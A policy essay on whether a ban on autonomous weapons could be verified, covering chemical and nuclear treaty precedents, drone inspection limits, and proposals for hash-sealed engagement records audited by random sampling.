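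The OPCW has also investigated attacks after they happened. In 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so finding a tank of it in a depot doesn't prove it was meant for use as a weapon. The investigators had to reconstruct the attacks from samples, munition fragments and witness accounts, which makes Ltamenah a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than the factory visits.

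### New START: counting warheads under covers

New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and 18 inspections a year. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that on some visits, inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained clear. Every missile carried a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled one left its factory. In the first year the two governments exchanged 1,800 such notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The US Air Force was also able to show Russian inspectors that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons, because technicians had physically altered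 the aircraft.

Inspections stopped when the pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and ended the data exchange, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" in 2024. The United States reached that conclusion by satellite and other remote means. A small excess over 1,550 would hardly be militarily significant, so remote monitoring was still adequate by Nitze's standard. But without inspectors, American officials could not be certain that Russia had broken the limit.

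### The CCW protocols: reports and consultation

No inspectorate checks compliance with the CCW's protocols. Members of the amended mines protocol report each year on how they carry it out, hold annual conferences and promise to consult each other about problems. The four articles of the blinding-laser protocol don't even require members to report.

Some of the rules are still easy to check on the ground. The mines protocol requires an anti-personnel mine to give a metal detector as strong a signal as eight grams of iron, so a clearance team that digs one up can test it. But nobody has the right to search another country's depots for illegal mines. A new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would probably also depend on checking weapons found in the field unless its negotiators added inspections, and drone wreckage is much harder to test than a mine.

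### Two drones on a table

Suppose an army has promised that a pilot will mark every target, and an inspector visits to check. She picks two drones from the same shelf. Drone A's software follows only targets that a pilot has marked. Drone B's software can do the same, but it can also search for listed objects and lock on when its detector finds one.

| What she checks | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
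| Airframe and warhead | Quadcopter with a two-kilogram charge | The same |
| Camera and computer | Present, to follow a marked target | The same parts, also used to find targets |
| Radio | Works | Works |
| Demonstration flight | Waits for the pilot's mark | Also waits, if the crew has switched the search function off |
| Program | Locks on only at a pilot's command | Locks on at a pilot's command or when the detector's score is high enough |
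| The next morning | May be running B's program | May be running A's program |

A and B differ only in their program, which is what an army least wants to show. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. In that case, even the code in A and B could be the same.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, nuclear inspectors measured the neutrons from a missile's warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one in a similar canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, for which inspectors have no comparable physical measurement.

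Armies own far more drones than missiles, but inspectors would only need to check a small sample. If one drone in a hundred had the banned program, an inspector who checked 299 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the army had 100,000 drones or two million. Inspection is difficult because each check may be inconclusive, and its result may be out of date by the next morning.

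Governments would also have little time to respond. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States would need many months to load extra warheads across its submarine fleet and several years to refill 50 empty missile silos, though it could load bombers within days or weeks. An army could update thousands of drones much faster, so an annual inspection that found nothing would do little to reassure its rivals about the next month.

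Even a perfect reading of the program would not show whether a person had meaningful control over an attack. Storing sarin is illegal for an army whoever is in charge of it, whereas meaningful human control depends on what a particular person knew, decided and could stop during a particular attack. Drone A would pass inspection even if its pilot marked targets from a list he had no time to read, as officers said they did with Lavender. An inspector who found Drone B's search function would show only what the drone could do, since its operators might keep that function off for the whole war.

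### Opening only part of the software

Mittelsteadt proposes protecting secrets by having inspectors read only the part of the software that controls force. On a drone that drops bombs, they would examine the release mechanism and trace where its instructions come from. If the instructions can come only from a human operator, the drone passes and the rest of its software stays closed. If the instructions could come from a closed part of the software, inspectors must assume that AI can release the bombs. Most existing weapons would need redesigning, because their software is too interconnected to divide this way.

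The proposal would be harder to apply to a drone that is itself the bomb. With terminal guidance, software steers even drone A into its target, so the steering has to accept instructions from AI. Inspectors would have to show instead that only a pilot can choose what the software follows. To do that, they would need to examine how the pilot's controls, the tracker and the detector are linked, and manufacturers have strong reasons to hide those links.

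Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips instead of examining the software. Mittelsteadt considers this a first check at best, because ordinary processors may be enough for a small drone. It would not help tell A from B, because they carry the same computer.

Inspectors could detect changes made after a visit by keeping a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A different hash at the next visit would show that the program had been updated but not why, and some makers of drone software send improvements to the front within weeks. A device on the drone could report the hash continuously, but CNAS warns that routine improvements on the eve of a war might then look like a breach. If the search function is only a setting stored outside the program, switching it on would not change the hash.

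Mittelsteadt's most ambitious idea is a sensor that monitors the electromagnetic emissions of a drone's electronics and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. Researchers used a similar method to detect malware more than 99% of the time. But he describes the sensor as theoretical, and its readings could be disturbed by jamming equipment, which is widespread at the front in Ukraine. Altmann concludes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that inspectors can hardly ever confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack by itself. He is a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, and he supports a ban, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

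### What partial measures would catch

Governments could still adopt measures that reveal some breaches and miss others.

| Measure | Breach it could reveal | Breach it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on size, range or warhead | A drone over the limit | Autonomous attacks by drones within the limit |
| Declarations and notification | A type that appears in battle but not on the list | A false statement about a listed drone's software |
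| Shared weapon-review practice | A ministry that skips reviews or sets no limit on search time | An update that nobody sends for review |
| Witnessed tests | A drone that ignores an abort command or leaves its search area | Software that behaves differently after the visitors leave |
| Export controls | Illegal shipments of drones, chips or cameras | A legal import that the buyer reprograms |
| Investigation of debris and incidents | A drone without a receiver; a swarm too large for its operators to control | A strike by a drone that burned or had encrypted memory |
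| Intelligence and whistleblowers | An order to let software choose targets | A crew that switches the function on without orders |

Limits on observable features are the easiest to check but the hardest to get armies to accept. New START counted what inspectors could see. It treated each heavy bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry 16 to 20, because the bombs were normally in storage. CNAS gives the example of banning all small armed drones because nobody can tell the autonomous ones apart, which would mean giving up remotely piloted ones too. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the best option for verification but is no longer realistic, since around 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024. A milder rule could require every armed drone to have a working receiver. Investigators could then have identified the Russian V2U drones without modems as illegal,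 but they could not have identified a drone whose software ignored its receiver.

Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, as European states have done for tanks. Such declarations would help investigators recognise wreckage. Sharing weapon reviews could reveal more without exposing any code, because a ministry could publish the maximum time a weapon may search for targets and keep its detector secret. Other governments would then know what limit the ministry's lawyers had approved, but not whether crews kept to it.

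Witnessed tests help catch honest mistakes but are much weaker against deliberate cheating. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. Drone software could similarly keep its search function off whenever satellite navigation showed that the drone was at a test range.

Export controls work where a few suppliers dominate. In 2020 the United States was able to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips because the factories making them used American equipment. But the object detectors in drones can run on cheap hardware, and the Russian V2U drone contained an Nvidia computer despite American restrictions on exporting advanced electronics to Russia. FlightGlobal's *Software regulation challenges UCAV proliferation* adds that a buyer could import an armed drone legally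 and then make it autonomous with a software change.

Kallenborn has more confidence in examining weapons after battle. Recovered drones may contain flight logs and video. He considers a missing receiver strong evidence of autonomy and a missing AI chip strong evidence against it. The second inference is risky for small drones, which Mittelsteadt notes may manage with an ordinary processor. Finding object-detection software doesn't prove autonomy either, because the standard free version of YOLOv5, the program reportedly found in the V2U, recognises 80 kinds of object, including people, whether or not its user wants to attack them. Reactions too fast for a person, or hundreds of drones adapting together, are better signs of autonomy, although a large formation flying a preprogrammed route can look much like drones adapting together.

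Intercepted orders could show what an army intended, but a government that publishes them may reveal how it got them. Whistleblowers, like the officers in the Lavender case, can describe practices that no inspector would see, but outsiders may be unable to confirm their accounts.

Together these measures can sometimes support a reasonable judgement, such as Bondar's on the V2U. But her judgement depended on wreckage, which Ukraine had only because it was under attack.

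### Turkey's objection to sharing source code

On 4 September 2026, hours before states adopted the Geneva text, Turkey stated that nothing in it requires "the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair agreed to include the statement in the record and invited comments, but nobody responded. Delegates were still finishing the report, so their silence doesn't mean that every state agreed. The Geneva text doesn't provide for inspections, but if a state proposes letting inspectors read a weapon's software in the talks of 2027 and 2028, the proposal is now likely to meet at least one objection.

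Turkey has military as well as commercial reasons for its reluctance. An enemy with a copy of a detector could test decoys and camouflage against it until it failed. Training data could reveal which vehicles an army expects to fight and how well its cameras see them. War on the Rocks describes a general dilemma for AI, in which each step that adds assurance may expose valuable information, while limiting the exposure leaves some uncertainty. Under New START, covers hid the design of warheads but let inspectors count them. Nobody has yet demonstrated an equivalent for the software that selects targets.

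Other states' views on inspecting source code are less clear. Britain's objection to the word "traceable" was not a position on inspections. An American advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, called arms control for weapons with AI "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended research into ways to verify it. Altmann, who quotes the commission, adds that governments that did not want arms control have sometimes used this argument as a pretext. Turkey's statement does not rule out witnessed tests, published search limits or records of attacks, none of which requires a state to hand over its code.

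### Is an unverifiable rule useless?

A sceptic would say that a rule nobody can check restrains only honest armies, and so gives cheats an advantage. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the journal version of the CNAS study, makes the ability to verify compliance a condition for banning particular uses of AI. The ICRAC (2018) working paper, from a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons, calls for strong compliance measures because armies could easily break the rules and might gain by doing so.

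Yet armies have kept some rules for long periods without formal inspections. CNAS lists the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the 1925 protocol against gas and the CCW as examples. In the Second World War, Germany had gas but did not use it against enemies who could retaliate with gas. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, no outside authority can force a state to respect an arms treaty, so states generally rely on reciprocity. The rules on gas and expanding bullets needed no inspectors because soldiers usually notice a gas attack, surgeons can recognise the wound from an expanding bullet, and the victims' army could respond to a breach.

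The same history shows when such rules fail. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a vast weapons programme after signing it. Laboratories are easy to hide, and an unused weapon leaves no victims as evidence. Syria's government used gas against people who could not retaliate. Rules against bombing cities collapsed in the Second World War, even though everyone could see the breaches, because each side thought it would gain more by bombing than by holding back.

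Autonomous weapons share the worst features of these cases, since armies want them and victims can seldom tell whether a person chose the target. Reciprocity would therefore be a weak safeguard. A government might miss a breach or retaliate when none had occurred.

An unverifiable rule would still have some effect inside armies that intend to obey it. No permanent body inspects compliance with the rules of distinction and proportionality, and armies often break them, but military lawyers also use them to stop attacks. Under a ban on autonomous attacks against people, engineers would have a reason to leave out that function, officers would have a reason to refuse orders to use it, and whistleblowers would know which facts to report. None of this would reassure an enemy, who would want evidence about actual attacks. The attacking army holds most of that evidence, so Altmann proposes that it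 seal a record of each attack for inspectors to check later.

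## Sealed engagement records: a proposal for proving human control

Altmann developed the idea with Mark Gubrud, then a researcher at Princeton University. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, called for a treaty that would require an accountable person to select every target and start every attack. It would exempt only a few human-supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells. Since nobody can prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, they wanted each army to be able to prove afterwards that a person had ordered a particular attack. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argued that it may therefore be easier to verify compliance with a requirement for human control than with a ban on a type of machine.

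### From the pilot's command to the inspector

Suppose a pilot marks a truck at 14:32 and a drone destroys it. The proposal would work roughly like this:

1. The control station saves the video and data that the pilot saw, the commands, and a camera view of the console and the pilot's hands. The record also contains codes for the pilot and the commander, stored in physical keys without which the weapon will not operate.
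2. A device at the console stores a hash of this record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because anyone could examine the design of its hardware and software.
3. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot and stores its time and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its code to the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact. The command must have the earlier time.
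4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the codes. The army keeps the records.
5. Months later, an inspector asks for the record of 14:32. She computes its hash and compares it with the code she already holds. If they match, she examines the record.

The third step fails if the drone destroys itself on impact. In Altmann's 2024 version, such a drone would send its data to the control station before the attack, and the station would compute both hashes.

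### How a hash seals a record

A toy version of the hash starts from zero and takes the digits of the command time, 14:32, one at a time. It adds each digit to the running total, squares the result, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new total. The totals are 1, 25, 784 and 653, so the hash is 653. If somebody later changes the time to 14:33, the hash becomes 232, and an inspector who holds only the original 653 can tell that the record has changed.

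This toy function has only 499 possible results, so a forger could quickly find a false record with the right hash. A standard function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Short records need extra protection. If a record contained only a time, a spy could hash all 1,440 minutes of the day and see which one matched. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record and revealing the number only when it opens that record.

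An enemy who stole the inspectors' database could tell how often a console had been in action, because each code comes with a time stamp. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore not quite right that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish". Later methods can hide this information. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on logs for AI agents, traces secure logs from chains of hashes to Merkle trees, which combine many hashes into one.

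If there are four attacks in a day, the army hashes each record, combines the first two hashes into one code and the last two into another, and combines those two codes into a single code for the day. It gives the inspectors only the day's code. To check the third attack, an inspector needs the third record, the hash of the fourth, and the combined code of the first two. She can then recompute the day's code without seeing the other three records. With a million records, she would need only about 20 extra codes.

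### What secure hardware has to guarantee

A matching hash shows that nobody changed the record after the army sealed it, but the army could have sealed a false one. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an ordinary signed log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves. People trust a flight recorder more because its manufacturer seals it and independent investigators open it. Sokolov suggests adding a security chip that measures which software is running and signs the result together with the log entry. In his experiment, the check accepted a sound record, flagged a changed AI model, and rejected an old signature and a forged outcome. He used an emulated chip and a stand-in for the model, so the experiment shows that the procedure works but not that real hardware would resist an attack.

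A glass box would have to run only the published program, protect its signing key even from the army that owns it, register every shot, and send out nothing but the codes. It would also need an accurate clock. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or two a day, and jamming can cut off satellite time. If a weapon fires within a fraction of a second of the command, a small error could make the shot appear to come before the command. Rival governments would have to trust that a chip made by one of them, or by a factory in a third country, met all these requirements. As Sokolov acknowledges, secure hardware shifts the need for trust to the chip's maker and whoever checks its reports.

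Even an accurate recorder at the console captures only the data that reached the console. *Spectrum of Liability* (2026), a paper on evidence from incidents at sea, identifies a similar gap in ships' recorders and logs in disputes over what a receiver actually picked up. It proposes collecting evidence closer to the sensors and having an outside service timestamp it. For a drone, that would mean sealing the camera's data on board.

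### Tools designed for data centres

Most of the recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns much larger machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of checks, from security features in chips to interviews and whistleblowers, but covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months. It notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

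*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the 2013 proposal. Its scheme would tap every cable into a data centre, hash all the traffic, and let an auditor later demand the data behind any hash. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor the other had supplied. This would avoid the main difficulty with the glass box, but it depends on conditions that a small drone cannot meet.

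| Condition | Data centre | Cheap drone |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary that inspectors can monitor | All traffic passes through known cables | The radio link may fail before impact |
| Equipment that is hard to hide | Specialised chips in large, power-hungry buildings | A small computer, often with ordinary parts |
| Time for inspection | Servers stay in place | The drone may fly once and explode |
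| Rare failures | About one per 50,000 hours of a chip's operation | Most missions may fail |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how quickly the second condition fails. Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw more than ten megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 advanced AI chips, but finding hidden computing power becomes intractable as sites shrink. The analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. Inspectors could track individual nuclear warheads more easily, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would use cryptography to track them without revealing secrets. But states have thousands of warheads and guard each one closely, whereas Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024.

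Hashes work equally well for drones, but cheap drones seldom have the hardware to protect the hashes. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), drones need tamper-proof logs, but hardware and resource limits have kept many such defences off low-cost models.

### How many records to audit

As with drones in a depot, an inspector needs only a random sample of the records, however long the log is. If a share *p* of the attacks in the log breaks the rule and she audits *n* complete records at random, her chance of finding at least one breach is

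1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of attacks break the rule, an auditor who checks 149 records has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.2% do, she needs to check 1,497. At an hour per record, 149 checks would take one person about four working weeks, and 1,497 would take about 37. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same formula to data centres, where 3,200 audits would detect a false-reporting rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence.

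The audit could deter cheating, but it would find very few of the breaches. In a log of a million attacks, 0.2% is 2,000 breaches, and 1,497 audits would on average find three. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every breach she sees. At a 2% breach rate, if she misses half of them, she needs 299 audits instead of 149 to have the same chance of detecting one. The army must also lodge its hashes before it learns which records she will choose. In 2014 Gubrud suggested a quota of random inspections in addition to inquiries into suspicious attacks.

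### Attacks that never enter the log

The calculation fails if an army can leave attacks out of its records. Suppose it carries out 10,000 attacks, of which 200 break the rule. If it omits 180 of those, only 20 of the remaining 9,820 records show a breach, and the inspector needs about 1,470 audits. If it omits all 200, *p* is zero. She could open all 9,800 records, find that every hash matches, and conclude that the army had obeyed the rule.

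Chains of hashes can expose an entry deleted after sealing, but not an attack that nobody entered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats searching for undeclared activity as a separate task from checking what a government declares. For drones, inspectors would need a second list of attacks, compiled from wreckage, videos, witnesses and the enemy's own records. If an army omitted 2% of its attacks, comparing 149 randomly chosen attacks from that list with the log would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from the log. In practice the list would not be a random sample of attacks, because an army that wanted to cheat would do it where there were few witnesses.

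Gubrud and Altmann would also register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation, so that inspectors could ask what had happened to each one. This could work for large drones that return to base. But at the 10 to 15% success rate that Ukrainian operators reported for small, cheap drones, an army that flew 10,000 missions would have at least 8,500 failures to explain, and could easily hide 200 secret attacks among them. Data centre operators could similarly blame missing results on broken hardware, but Cankaya and colleagues expect only about 96 failures a day among 200,000 chips, so a large number of extra failures would look suspicious.

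The physical keys would help if a weapon could not fire without them, but an army could build other weapons without the lock.

### Jammed links and lost drones

A pilot may mark a truck and lose the link a few seconds later. If the drone carries on under terminal guidance, the console's record shows that a person chose the target, but not whether the drone hit that truck or a bus that passed in front of it. The record also wouldn't show whether the drone picked a new target after losing contact.

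Treaty drafters would have to decide how to treat gaps in the records. Counting every gap as a breach would let an enemy make a law-abiding army look guilty by jamming its drones, while excusing every gap would let cheats blame jamming. Inspectors could compare units that faced similar jamming and question those with unusually many gaps, though the comparison would prove nothing about a particular attack.

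Storing the missing data on the drone would help only if the drone survived and its owner recovered it. If the enemy found it first, the data might reveal how the owner's army fights. Encryption reduces that risk, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists the secure disposal of drone hardware as a research gap.

### A recorded approval may not be a judgement

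Gubrud and Altmann set a high standard for human control. The commander must be able to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's target recognition, and must hold fire if the information is insufficient. A sealed record would give inspectors much better evidence of whether this standard was met than examining a drone in a depot would. It could show that an officer saw a blurred image for two seconds, or that he approved 60 targets in 20 minutes.

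The record would not show what the officer had heard in the corridor or whether he was thinking about the target. If auditors looked only at the time he took, he could satisfy them by waiting 30 seconds before pressing the button. They would learn more from his refusals and from exercises with planted errors, because automation bias can affect even an officer who takes his time. A treaty would still need to specify how much information and time a decision requires, and the 2013 paper gives no figures for either.

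The evidence needed also depends on which rule applies. Under the American directive, a commander may send a munition to search for armoured vehicles without choosing each one. Her record would have to contain the list of target types, the boundary of the search area, the time limit, the software version and what she knew about civilians in the area. It could prove that she had set limits, but not that anyone had decided to attack a particular vehicle.

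### Secrecy and cost

Altmann would let the army hold back its records until they no longer affected the fighting. He thinks this could take months, though probably not much more than a year. That looks optimistic for a war like the one in Ukraine, where a year-old recording could still show how crews choose targets and how well their cameras work at night. The records also identify people who might face prosecution, which gives a government another reason to get rid of them.

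A government can refuse to hand over a record even if the record has been hashed. States could agree by treaty to presume that a government which refuses has broken the rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be unfair if an enemy missile had destroyed the server holding the record. Keeping encrypted copies in several places would make claims of lost records less common and less believable.

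Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, and notes that armed forces already record such attacks routinely. He is probably right about large drones. Storage would be cheap for small ones too, since a million records of 60 megabytes each would fit on a few hard drives. But if each glass box cost $20, equipping two million drones would cost $40 million, the price of 40,000 drones at $1,000 each. Putting boxes only at the control stations would cost far less, because one crew flies many drones, but inspectors would lose the independent record of the shot.

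### What a trial would look like

Nobody appears to have tested the whole system. Hash functions are in everyday use, but Altmann wrote in 2024 that the glass boxes still had to be developed, that weapons that destroy themselves needed their own rules, and that researchers should study ways to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues say their data centre device still needs empirical validation.

Altmann proposes starting with simulations and then having states test hardware together, as governments have done for nuclear disarmament. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state and Britain inspected its mock warhead, so the two could practise without exposing a real one. Two willing governments could run a similar exercise with drones carrying dummy charges.

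In a trial, one government might fly 600 attacks on a test range. A separate team would secretly make 12 of them autonomous, jam some of the links, withhold several records and forge others before sealing. Inspectors from the other government would receive the hashes and the debris, and audit 149 of the attacks. If every record were available, they would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one autonomous attack. The trial would measure how many breaches they recognised, how many crews they wrongly accused, and how much another team could learn about the drones from the same data. It should include cheap drones that explode on impact, because a trial with only large, reusable drones would avoid the hardest problems.

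### A state that audits its own forces

A government could also begin alone. Its crews would file their hashes with an office outside their chain of command, such as a military prosecutor or a parliamentary auditor. The separation matters because trust in the operator fails when the operator is a party to the dispute, as a brigade accused of an unlawful attack would be. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes this point about commercial logs.

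Several weak points would become less serious. The auditor could read secret records immediately, compare them with the number of drones issued, and punish crews whose records went missing. She could also find units that were approving targets too quickly, before a foreign investigator or journalist did. If the records also covered planning, they could show whether software had proposed the target of a strike like the one on the school in Minab, and how old the file on that target was.

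None of this would reassure a rival, because a government that ordered autonomous attacks could also order its auditor to keep quiet. Altmann suggests an intermediate step that needs no treaty, in which a trusted third party holds the hashes. A government falsely accused of letting a drone choose its target could publish the record of that attack, and the third party could confirm that nobody had altered it since. But the government would decide which records to publish, and would have little reason to release one that proved the accusation true.
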